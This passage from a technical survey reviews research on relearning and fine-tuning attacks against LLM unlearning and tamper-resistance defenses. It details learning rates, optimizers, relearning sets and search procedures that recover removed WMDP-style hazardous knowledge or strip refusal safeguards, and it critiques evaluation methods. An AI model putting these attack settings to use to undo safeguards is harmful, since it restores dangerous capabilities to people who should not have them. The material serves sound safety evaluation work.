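Chen and colleagues tested five optimizers and write that "three of the five settings fail to constitute an attack at all". The three are plain SGD, SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients), and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW. Adafactor also roughly halved the utility of the RMU and NPO models. AdamW's largest rise was 0.099, so it fails the 0.10 rule too, and only Adagrad passes. Hossain and colleagues avoided the problem of a single shared learning rate by having their program choose the optimizer and the rate together, in 70 trials on a Llama model. Adding SGD and Adafactor to the options produced no stronger attack than AdamW alone.

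Longer attacks recovered more from every model. After one epoch, extraction strength was 0.137 in the NPO model and 0.120 in the FRP model, nearly as low as in the never-taught model. After ten epochs, it reached 0.820 and 0.752, but only 0.365 in the never-taught model, so most of the recovered material had probably remained in the NPO and FRP models after unlearning.

Chen and colleagues tested 18 settings, of which eight passed their rule, and FRP had the lowest extraction strength of the unlearned models in all eight. That is decent support for their method, but they changed one thing at a time, which left untested nearly all of the 750 possible combinations of five learning rates, five optimizers, six relearning sets and five lengths. For example, every alternative relearning set ran for one epoch at 1e-5. Nobody knows whether the RMU model that resisted this short run on the retain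 set would also have resisted ten epochs at 2e-5.

### Tuning the attack on the wrong model

The most effective learning rate differs from model to model. In Chen and colleagues' sweep, the RMU model recovered most at 2e-5, while NPO, FRP and the never-taught model all peaked at 5e-5. A tester who tuned the rate on the never-taught model and then attacked every model at 5e-5 would have measured the RMU model's extraction strength as 0.358 instead of 0.611. The tester could not have spotted the problem from the never-taught model, whose utility fell by only 9% at that rate.

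In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose the attack's learning rate once for each base model, using the undefended version, and kept it for all nine defenses in the TOFU tests. Their method aims to stop a released model from learning forbidden material through later fine-tuning. Many units in a language model pass their input through a gate function that is almost flat for strongly negative inputs, so the gradient there is close to zero. The method finds the gates that respond most when the model learns forbidden material, and trains the model to keep those gates in the flat region.

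This gives every defense the same attack, but an attacker facing a defense that shrinks gradients would raise the learning rate. A toy network in the paper illustrates this, though Li and colleagues built it to show something else. One training step at learning rate η raises the forbidden score by η in the ordinary network and by ηδ² in the sealed one, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, the sealed network learns a quarter as much. The attacker can cancel that by multiplying the learning rate by four. In the toy network, the higher rate doesn't affect how ordinary input is handled, because the forbidden example sends no gradient to the part that handles it.

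In real models, AdamW already compensates for some of the shrinkage, and a higher learning rate may damage other abilities. Only a new sweep on the defended model would show whether sealing blocks learning or slows it by a factor that the attacker can undo. The measured shrinkage was modest, with the average slope of the selected gates falling by about 23% on the attacker's data.

Tuning on the undefended model doesn't guarantee a working attack either. After five epochs, extraction strength was 90.9% in the undefended Qwen3.5-9B but only 6.7% in the undefended Qwen3.5-2B. Gradient sealing scored 4.4% and NPO 5.1% on the smaller model, but the attack barely worked there even without a defense. Li and colleagues nonetheless used this model to look more closely at resistance over time. The model can learn such facts, since a 100-step attack at a learning rate of 4e-6 raised the NPO version's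 score from 11.2% to 32.6% in a preliminary experiment with a different split of the questions.

The TOFU models in that paper had never learned the forbidden facts, so those tests measure new learning. The paper's WMDP tests measure recovery, using an attack with a fixed learning rate of 4e-6. Tuning the rate on the undefended model would not have worked, because that model already knew the answers and its score could not show whether an attack restored anything.

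All three unlearning papers tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, which allows a rough comparison.

| Source | Relearning set | Learning rate | Questions | RMU after attack | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRIAGE* | 50 forget-set documents | 1e-5 | Biology and cybersecurity | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Retain set | 1e-5 | Cybersecurity | 42.4% | 44.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Forget-set documents the defense had not used | 4e-6 | Biology and cybersecurity | 33.7% | 54.6% |

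RMU fails almost completely in the first two rows but keeps most of its effect in the third, even after 125 steps, about twice as many as in the *TRIAGE* attack. The teams trained their own RMU models with different settings, so the learning rate may not fully explain the difference. But a reader who saw only the third result would think much better of RMU than the other two justify.

### Searching for the strongest attack

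TamperBench tests refusal safeguards by checking whether a model still declines harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it. Hossain and colleagues say their toolkit could evaluate safeguards based on ignorance, but they leave those out of this paper, so their scores do not measure how much removed knowledge an attack brings back. However, their way of choosing attacks would work just as well for a recovery experiment.

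Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. For eight of the attacks, the search program Optuna ran 40 trials on each model, using the result of each trial to choose the next configuration. The learning rate could range from 1e-6 to 1e-3, and the attack could last up to 1,024 steps. Optuna also chose between two schedules and three prompt formats, and picked the rank for attacks that used LoRA. The researchers discarded trials that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. From the rest, they reported the trial with the highest harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest attack on each model scored above 0.74.

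This design avoids the problem in the gradient-sealing paper because it tunes the attack to each model. But the best of 40 noisy scores will often be a lucky one, so a tester should rerun the winning configuration with new seeds. The search is also limited to its listed options, and the published list doesn't include warmup, although a longer warmup was one of the changes that broke TAR. In Hossain and colleagues' results, the released TAR model's worst score was 0.12 below the undefended model's. A search that included warmup might have closed some of that gap.

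### Ten percent of what?

Without a limit on how much ability the model may lose, the search can select attacks that ruin it. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit, the configuration that scored highest for harm on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may comply with any request, but it is unlikely to give much useful help. Loosening the limit from 10% to 20% also raised harm scores, most for two of the smaller Qwen models.

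The program optimized only for harm, and Hossain and colleagues applied the limit on lost ability afterwards. Some of the 40 trials may therefore have gone to settings that damage the model badly, and a search that took ability into account from the start might find stronger usable attacks. They also measured ability on only 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the standard error is about two points and the limit allows a drop of 4.5, so a trial near the limit can pass or fail partly by chance.

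The utility limit also depends on which model it is measured against. Hossain and colleagues compare each attacked model with the same model before the attack. The released TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model, so an attacked TAR model needs only about 16% to count as usable. Measuring against a model without the defense could set the floor too high. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the FRP model started with a utility of 0.405, compared with 0.593 for the never-taught model, and no attack raised it above 0.508. If the floor were 90% of the never-taught model's utility, or about 0.534, no attacked FRP model would count as usable, and FRP would look perfectly robust because it had damaged the model so much.

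Chen and colleagues adjusted the strength of RMU and FRP until the two had similar utility, then compared them. Extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much in the RMU models as in the FRP models. FRP's advantage therefore isn't only a side effect of a weaker model.

A utility floor can be especially misleading when every defense faces the same learning rate. Li and colleagues report the highest extraction strength among attacked models that keep at least 90% of a reference utility. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this is 50.8% with no defense and 4.4% with NPO. After five epochs, however, extraction strength was nearly equal, at 19.4% with no defense and 20.0% with NPO. Because 20.0% is higher than the reported 4.4%, the NPO model must have been below the utility floor at that point.

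Their defended models could start with as little as 95% of the reference utility, which leaves little room for an attack that lowers utility further. A lower learning rate might have kept the NPO model above the floor while it learned the same facts. The results for other sizes suggest that the figure is fragile. With NPO, it was 47.1% for the smallest of the three Llama models and 95.8% for the largest.

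### Weak attacks and strong ones

Some of the defenses in TamperBench had done well in their own papers against weaker attacks. To test how much attack strength mattered, Hossain and colleagues built a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful training data, which at their batch size of 16 is at most about 20 harmful examples. They searched for the strongest such attack on the undefended model and tuned each defense's settings against it. They then repeated the search on the resulting models, using both weak and full-strength attacks.

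Booster, one of the defenses, trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning achieves as little as possible. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster's settings cut the harm score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The base version of Llama-3-8B started from the same score, but tuning lowered it only to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Every defended model, tuned or not, scored 0.82 or more after the full-strength attack.

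A paper that tested only the weakened attack could have accurately reported that Booster almost completely protected Qwen3-8B against an attack with 64 steps and 20 harmful examples. That result could apply to a company whose training data accidentally includes a little harmful text, but an attacker with the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps or 20 examples.

The order of the steps also matters. An attack is a poor test of a defense that was tuned against it, because the tuning may have fitted the defense to that attack's exact settings. The second search makes the comparison informative.

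### What a search costs

Searching over settings with 40 trials for each of eight attacks on 21 models takes 6,720 fine-tuning runs, each followed by two tests. Hossain and colleagues did not search over settings for the ninth attack, because one run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. That attack was comparatively mild on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, perhaps because it is weaker or perhaps because they ran it at only one setting. For their two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, they cut the search to 30 trials and tried only one or two attacks.

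Compute requirements like these are the best argument for a common test that takes little compute. Small research groups can run it, and other teams can repeat it exactly, whereas two teams that search different ranges may report different maximums for the same model. It also catches most failures. About 63 steps were enough to show that the knowledge was still easy to recover after five of the unlearning methods in the *TRIAGE* paper, so running 40 trials on those models would have added very little.

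A single attack run is much less informative when a model withstands it, because the attack may have been wrong for that model. A sweep over a few learning rates is a reasonable next step for these models. In Chen and colleagues' data, testing 2e-5 and 5e-5 as well as 1e-5 would have found the highest recovery for every unlearned model in their sweep, using three times the compute of one run. That result comes from a single small model trained with AdamW, so other models may need a different range. A full search can be reserved for methods that withstand the smaller sweep and for claims about what a determined attacker could do.

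### Predicting robustness without an attack

Some researchers hope to avoid attacks altogether by examining the weights. Chen and colleagues propose a score called the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap:

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

D lists the squared change unlearning made to each weight. F lists how important each weight is for the forget set relative to the retain set, and R lists the reverse. The cosine is high when two lists have similar patterns, so the score is high when unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forget set.

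During fine-tuning, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the signal coming into it. If a weight receives a signal only when the model reads forgotten material, training on retain data will hardly move it, so a change that unlearning made there should survive. Chen and colleagues point out that this argument weakens once the attacker has forget data, because that data produces those signals again.

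They checked the score on 30 unlearned models, using the combined attack on both sets. The rank correlation between FRAG and the rise in extraction strength was −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The plain distance between the old and new weights, a predictor proposed in earlier work, had a correlation of −0.36. Leaving out the FRP models, which Chen and colleagues designed on the same principle as the score, barely changed FRAG's result. The score takes 25 seconds on a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with about half an hour for their shortest attack.

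But that correlation describes only one attack. Among the 3-billion-parameter models in the table of relearning sets, selective pruning has a FRAG score nearly 200 times that of RMU, which should make it far more robust. Under the combined attack, it is more robust, as extraction strength rises by 0.289 with selective pruning and by 0.776 with RMU. Under the retain-only attack, the order reverses, with rises of 0.123 for selective pruning and 0.024 for RMU. This fits poorly with the theory, which should apply best when the attacker has only retain data.

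*TRIAGE* reports a similar link for its own measure, CoFi, which tracks how much unlearning changes the size of the model's gradients on forget-set text. Across eight models that had not collapsed, the correlation between CoFi and the gain from the attack was 0.76. Unlearning had barely changed three of the eight, which showed almost no change in CoFi and almost no gain. Among the other five, the rank correlation was −0.3. Five models are too few to show that the relationship is actually negative, but the 0.76 clearly depends on the difference between changed and unchanged models. The attack also returned all five to their original accuracy, so their gains contain little information about robustness for any measure to predict.

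Using CoFi instead of an attack doesn't save time either. A full *TRIAGE* evaluation takes two to three hours for each of the smaller models, while a 500-step unlearning run takes 10 to 15 minutes on the same hardware. At that speed, the relearning attack's 63 steps would take a couple of minutes.

Checking a predictor against the highest recovery found in a search would make it depend less on one choice of attack. Evaluators would need to run this compute-heavy search at least once for each new kind of unlearning, because a predictor that works for pruning may fail for a method that changes the model differently.

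## Retraining on some forgotten facts to recover others

If an attacker trains a model on the same facts used to test it, a high score may only show that the model learned them again. Comparing it with a model that was never taught those facts would help check this, but most large models have no such counterpart. In October 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that can't be inferred from them.

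### Separate facts for the attack and the test

The method needs facts that are independent of one another. Someone who knew everything in the training data except one of these facts should still be unable to guess it. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. The tester splits the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and applies unlearning to both. The attacker trains the unlearned model on T, and the tester measures its accuracy on V. Deeb and Roger call this attack retraining on T.

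Retraining on a fact about the Spanish king can recover one about Pac-Man if unlearning only trained the model to get such questions wrong in general. Training on T reverses that behavior, and the model also recovers the facts in V because the tester unlearned both sets in the same way. If unlearning removed the facts in V from the weights, reversing the behavior won't recover them.

High accuracy on V shows that the weights still depend on the true answers, since neither T nor guesswork could supply them. The unlearning has then failed the mutual-information definition of removal given earlier. The developer's aim is to find the unlearning method

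U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[ Accuracy_V( Attack_T( U_{T∪V}(θ) ) ) ]

where θ is the original model's weights and E is the average over random splits. Reading from the inside outwards, the developer unlearns T and V, the attacker attacks using T, and the tester measures accuracy on V. The attacker wants the attack that makes this accuracy as high as possible, and the developer wants the method that keeps the attacker's best result as low as possible.

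### At least 88% recovery

Deeb and Roger ran their main experiments on Llama 3 8B with four datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Twentieth-century events and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions left after aggressive filtering of 3,260 | Pretraining |
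| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning |

Each attack used 628 facts for T and 157 for V. The team used plain statements of the facts for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, so a method could not succeed just by suppressing one question format. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) and training on random incorrect answers. For the main results, the team allowed unlearning to lower retain accuracy by at most 5%.

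The attack brought accuracy on all three pretraining datasets close to its original level, with recovery rates of at least 88%. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent this. On Years, the attack still recovered much of the forgotten material when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%, so the retain requirement doesn't explain why the facts stayed in the model. With a wider search over learning rates and epochs, fine-tuning also raised the RepNoise model's accuracy as high as it raised the original model's.

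### Checking that the facts are independent

This method depends on retraining on T not teaching the model the facts in V. Deeb and Roger checked this for Random Birthdays by running the attack on a model that had never seen the birthdays. The model's best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They could not run this check on the other datasets because the model had already learned those facts in pretraining. For those datasets, they relied on filtering and on grouping questions by subject.

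A check of this kind can fail even when the facts look unrelated. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. They attribute this to spurious correlations in the data. Overlap between training and test questions could also explain it, because the dataset has ten questions about each author and the split may not have kept authors apart. In both cases, a tester who skipped the check would mistake new learning for recovery.

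### Correcting the recovery rate for guessing

The recovery rate divides the attacked unlearned model's accuracy on V by the attacked original's, so guessing alone keeps it well above zero. Subtracting chance from both scores solves this:

corrected rate = (unlearned model − chance) / (original model − chance)

When the original model scores 65%, a reported recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scored 57.2%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a corrected rate of 32.2 / 40, or about 80%. The size of the correction depends on the original model's score.

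| Original model after attack | Reported rate if nothing remains | Corrected value of a reported 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 63% | 68% |
| 65% | 38% | 80% |
| 90% | 28% | 83% |

So the correction doesn't overturn the result, but it matters a great deal when the original model was weak. It also magnifies noise. If the original model scores 65%, an error of 5.5 points in the unlearned model's score moves the reported rate by about 8 points and the corrected rate by about 14.

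Papers also calculate the recovery rate differently, so it helps to check the formula. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses the same attack but subtracts accuracy after unlearning from accuracy after the attack. An unlearning method that removes nothing can therefore score near zero, just like one that removes everything.

### Choosing the learning rate on the test facts

Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy on V after each of six epochs, and kept the best result. An attacker who doesn't know the answers to V could not pick the best result this way. Picking it also favours lucky scores. If a model guessed on 157 questions in 36 independent trials, its best score would average about 32%. Scores from successive epochs of one run are far from independent, so the real effect of luck is smaller, but it could still account for much of the 31.2% in the birthday check.

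This bias can't account for the main result, because it adds only a few points and the attack restored nearly everything. If the original model goes through the same search, its score also rises, and part of the bias cancels out in the ratio. The bias matters most when a score is slightly above chance and the tester has to decide whether any knowledge remains. A cleaner design would train on three of the five groups of questions, choose the learning rate on the fourth and test on the fifth.

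### Facts learned by fine-tuning

The birthdays behaved differently from the pretraining facts. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%. If the original model scored 95%, a rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of about 33%, or a corrected rate of 12%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU usually does, could make unlearning look more robust than it is on knowledge from pretraining. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind.

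An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result for these methods. In that version, a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. After an ICLR reviewer asked about duplicates, the team replaced them, and the attack no longer recovered most of the information. The paper doesn't explain why a few repeated names made such a difference, which is a good reason to be cautious about both results.

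### Facts hidden one at a time

Retraining on T might miss knowledge that a model suppresses separately for each fact, because undoing the suppression of some facts would not undo it for the rest. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still contained the facts after unlearning. They first trained it on the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze the first half, where the knowledge was, and unlearned the birthdays by changing only the second half. The retain set contained other random birthdays, so the model had to suppress some people's birthdays and keep giving those of others.

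This took an extensive search over settings and many attempts. The best version scored 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on T quickly raised the score on the forgotten birthdays to 83%.

The result makes it somewhat more likely that gradient difference removed the ordinary birthdays, since the attack could recover similar facts when they were present. But a failed attack is only evidence of removal and doesn't prove it. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a separate place, such as a different layer, training on T might not recover V. The method also doesn't cover general skills such as programming, which are hard to split into independent facts.

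### Layered unlearning and attacks with raw text

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built models designed so that retraining on some forgotten facts would not recover the others. They suspected that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so an attack on any part of the set recovers all of it. Their method divides the forget set into folds. With folds A, B and C, it first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. It then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. If each stage adds its own suppressing mechanism, an attacker who trains on C should undo only the last one, and the earlier ones should still suppress A.

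The team tested this on Zephyr-7B, attacking with multiple-choice questions, as Deeb and Roger had, and with raw text on the same material. The table gives WMDP accuracy after the attack for ordinary RMU and its layered version.

| Number of folds | Trained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, questions | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A | 43% | 50% | 26% | 36% |
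| 3 | A | C | 45% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| 4 | B | A | 46% | 47% | 29% | 51% |

Layering protected the folds unlearned early against an attacker who had the later ones, but it did not protect the later folds against an attacker who had the early ones. The last row shows how much the form of the relearning set can matter. Retraining on questions left the layered model's accuracy near chance, which a tester could have taken as evidence that the knowledge was gone. Retraining on raw text raised it to 51%, higher than ordinary RMU.

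Whether questions or raw text make the stronger attack depends on the dataset and the unlearning method, although Qian and colleagues call raw text stronger. On MMLU, raw text was much stronger for the RMU models. On Years, it was sometimes weaker. When they trained the layered RMU model on B and C, accuracy on A was 43% with questions and 32% with raw text. For SimNPO, the choice between them made little consistent difference. They used a single learning rate, 1e-6, with eight epochs for questions and five for text. They defend this setting because it broke both ordinary methods, but the best setting for a layered model may be different. Raw text may also contain background that helps with other folds, so part of its advantage could be new learning.

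Measured recovery can also depend on how the test scores answers. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy after fine-tuning when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Recovery was weaker, particularly for NPO, when the test compared the probabilities of the full answer texts.

Qian and colleagues calculate their own recovery rate by dividing the layered model's gain by the ordinary model's gain. They count any starting score below 25% as 25%. In the first row of the table, the layered model scored 15% on A before the attack, so its gain counts as 1 point instead of 11, and the rate is 0.06 instead of 0.69. The adjustment is reasonable because rising from 15% to 26% only brings a model back to about chance. But a score that far below chance may also mean that the model retains enough knowledge to avoid the correct answers.

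### Sharpness-aware unlearning and its re-test

Another approach tries to make unlearning hold up when the weights move. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, adapted sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also perform well. Their version solves

min_θ max_{‖δ‖≤ρ} L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

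L_forget is low when the model has forgotten the material. At each step, the program finds the small weight change δ, no larger than ρ, that would most undo the forgetting. It then updates the model so that the material stays forgotten even after that change. The constant λ sets how much the retain set counts.

Fan and colleagues claimed that SAM and similar techniques "consistently improve the resistance" of unlearning to relearning attacks. They attacked Zephyr-7B by retraining it on 20, 40 or 60 forget-set samples for one epoch, or on 20 samples for up to three epochs, and averaged the results over five random trials. The figures below are accuracy on WMDP biology.

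| Method | Before attack | 20 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

SAM helped in every case, but these attacks were very small. Its benefit for RMU never exceeded 5 points, and its benefit for NPO shrank from 13 points with 20 samples to 8 with 60.

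Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a much longer attack, retraining Llama-3.1-8B on T for 100 epochs for filtered WMDP questions and 30 epochs for Years. They ran six base unlearning methods with and without SAM. Some of these methods used two techniques from earlier work by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction on forget text, and CIR filters out the most common patterns from each unlearning update. The table shows how many points SAM added to accuracy on V after the attack, so negative numbers mean that SAM helped.

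| Base method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | +0.7 | −6.6 | −0.3 |
| NPO | +0.6 | −4.8 | −0.5 |
| RMU | −1.1 | −0.8 | +1.3 |
| RMU with CIR | −1.3 | −14.6 | −0.8 |
| MLP Breaking | −8.4 | −10.3 | −4.1 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | −8.7 | +1.7 | −2.5 |

SAM helped in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.3 to 14.6 points. Xiao and colleagues describe its benefits as limited and inconsistent, which is fair for NPO and RMU on their own. One entry is doubtful because MLP Breaking with SAM has identical results on cybersecurity and Years in every column, probably because of a copying error. The longer attack may explain why SAM helped NPO less here than in the original paper, though the two teams also used different models and questions.

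Xiao and colleagues propose an alternative based on how a model's activations vary. A few directions account for most of the variation across texts, and the team found that unlearning mostly changes the activations along these dominant directions. Relearning then reverses those changes first. In their simplified model, the share of the change that an attack reverses along direction k is

1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · steps)

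where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of another's variance, an attack that reverses 90% of the change along the stronger direction reverses only about 2% along the weaker one. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. The formula by itself predicts slower recovery rather than none, but they argue that the weaker directions would resist even a long attack because the gradients from different examples cancel out.

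MCU lowered accuracy after the attack in all 12 comparisons in the main results. It lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on average, compared with 4.1 for SAM on the same base methods and datasets, so MCU's advantage over SAM is mostly that it works more reliably. On cybersecurity, MLP Breaking with CIR had an accuracy after the attack of 28.5% with SAM and 31.6% with MCU.

Differences this small are hard to judge because V has only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, a fifth of the 203 and 144 in the filtered WMDP sets. Xiao and colleagues also chose how many directions to leave out partly based on accuracy after the attack, which makes the defence look stronger, just as choosing the learning rate on V makes an attack look stronger. The effect was probably modest, because most of the values they tried gave similar results. They don't report the original model's accuracy after the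 same attack, so readers can't calculate a recovery rate to compare with the 88% that Deeb and Roger found.

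## Relearning from small, related or unrelated data

Deeb and Roger's attacker had 628 of the forgotten facts to train on. Many attackers have far less, perhaps a few public articles on the subject, and a company fine-tuning a model for its own work may have no related text. In these cases, the results depend on how many distinct examples the relearning set contains and how close they are to the forgotten material.

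An attacker with few examples can train on them repeatedly, but this doesn't always make up for the small set. In Fan and colleagues' tests, three passes over 20 forget-set samples restored as much as one pass over 60 after unlearning with NPO alone, but much less than the single pass when unlearning also used SAM. Both attacks take the same number of steps at a fixed batch size, so a budget stated only in steps would not distinguish them.

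### Benign relearning

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues tested whether a relearning set that doesn't contain the answers can still restore them. They called this benign relearning and used three main settings.

The first used TOFU's fictitious authors, and the second used WMDP and public medical articles. The team picked 15 test questions, had GPT-4 write general background on the questions' subjects from public sources, and used a second prompt to remove any answers from the text. GPT-4 then graded free-text replies to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent with LoRA, and 5.20 after relearning.

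In the third setting, the team trained a Llama-2 chat model to memorise eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel, unlearned them, and then fine-tuned the model on general, GPT-written facts about the three main characters. The model again reproduced some of the novel's sentences word for word, although the relearning set contained none of them.

### The fictitious-author test

The first setting has the clearest control. Hu and colleagues took Phi-1.5 trained on all of TOFU and used gradient ascent to unlearn 200 question-answer pairs about 10 authors. For each author, the relearning set named one book and left out the other titles. For the invented writer Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, it named *Promise by the Seine*. The test asked for his other books, and the correct answer was *Le Petit Sultan*.

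An attempt succeeded if the output contained the exact title of a book left out of the relearning set. "The Whispering Heart" did not count as *The Whisper of Hearts*, so the measure misses partial recovery. But a model is very unlikely to match an invented title by luck, so guessing scores about zero, compared with 25% on a four-option test.

The unlearned model in this table had gone through 30 steps of gradient ascent. The attack then fine-tuned it using LoRA with a learning rate of 2e-4 and a batch size of 8. The control applied the same fine-tuning to an ordinary Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU.

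| Relearning steps | Unlearned model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 0% |
| 30 | 40% | 0% |
| 48 | 30% | 0% |
| 60 | 20% | 0% |

With ten authors, each 10 points presumably represents one author, so the success rates at 30 and 48 steps differ by a single success. Still, the outputs are consistent with a decline. When asked for Al-Kuwaiti's other book, the model answered incorrectly after 15 steps and correctly after 30. After 48 steps it produced "Promise by the River Algiers", which resembles the title it had been training on. A tester who measured only at 60 steps would have reported half the peak success rate. Models with less unlearning recovered more, with success rates above 70%.

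### What the control rules out

The control shows that the relearning set did not teach the model the missing titles. If the set had contained a title, or if the model could have worked it out from the author's other details, the control model should sometimes have produced it too. The recovered titles must therefore have come from information still in the unlearned model's weights.

The control model had seen none of TOFU's 200 authors, but perfect unlearning would remove knowledge of only the ten forgotten ones. A model trained on the other 190 would therefore be a better reference. The difference matters little for arbitrary book titles, but it could matter for facts that can be inferred from patterns in the retained data.

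A reference model retrained without the forgotten facts may also score well after a relearning attack. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tested knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" as relations between lists of numbers. The reference model recovered some of the forgotten facts after the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model. A tester who assumed that the reference would stay at zero would have counted this as a failure of unlearning.

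The medical setting has no comparable control, because Zephyr learned the material in pretraining. The evidence there depends on GPT-4 having removed all the answers from the relearning set, and on the background text not helping the model work them out.

### Does the topic matter?

Hu and colleagues also compared relearning sets on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, after unlearning with gradient ascent.

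| Relearning set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Related general knowledge, in German | 43.8% |
| Related general knowledge, in English | 47.8% |

They explain such results by suggesting that unlearning makes each forgotten word less likely but may leave the links between words in place, so training on one word can bring back another. To test this, they had a model memorise lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. They then fine-tuned the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, it produced the pair in 100% of tests when the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, 23% when it had appeared three times, and 0% when it had appeared once.

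In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that compares relearning on highly related text, loosely related text and meaningless filler (Lorem Ipsum). They scored recovery by how much of the original model's answer reappeared, in the same order, in the relearned model's answer. For an NPO model on WMDP, this score rose from 0.080 to 0.261 with highly related text, 0.169 with general biology and 0.146 with Lorem Ipsum. They concluded that recovery tends to grow with relevance. But in their test on famous people, text about car brands restored slightly more of the NPO model's answers (0.259) than text about films and celebrities (0.247).

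*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, published in February 2026, identified two problems with this comparison. The relearning sets differed in size, and each attack ran for one epoch, so larger sets received more steps. Recovery also rose and fell within a run, so a single measurement could miss the peak. The team gave every set the same number of steps within each benchmark (nine for WMDP) and reported the best score during training. The advantage of highly related text largely disappeared, and on the Harry Potter questions even Lorem Ipsum did about as well.

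Unequal step counts can't explain all of the original ranking. On WMDP, the team used the same number of steps for the highly related and loosely related sets, and their order changed depending on when the team measured. The Lorem Ipsum result is also hard to interpret, because if unlearning has damaged a model's ability to write, almost any fine-tuning may make its answers more like the original ones without restoring a specific fact.

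### Sentence form and the 47-step test

The same team proposed that similar sentence form drives recovery more consistently than similar topic. They used TOFU again, with a Llama-2 chat model that had unlearned the same ten authors. The test questions all asked for an author's full name, usually giving place and date of birth as clues. One began "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City".

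One relearning set contained every other question about the ten forgotten authors, such as their genres and awards. The other asked for full names in the same way as the test, but about authors from the retain set. The team measured similarity of form as

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

where "edits" is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. On average, the same-form set scored 0.451 against the test questions and the same-topic set 0.235.

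Each attack used LoRA for up to 47 steps, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 1e-4. The first two columns of results show how often an unlearned model gave the exact name. The last column gives the same measure for a model trained on TOFU without the ten authors, which scored the same after either attack.

| Steps | Same topic | Same form | Never-taught model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
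| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The gap is too large to be explained by luck on a few questions. It is especially striking because the same-topic set contained the authors' names and, in at least one case, the name together with the birthplace. After training on "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City", the model still didn't name him when asked who was born there.

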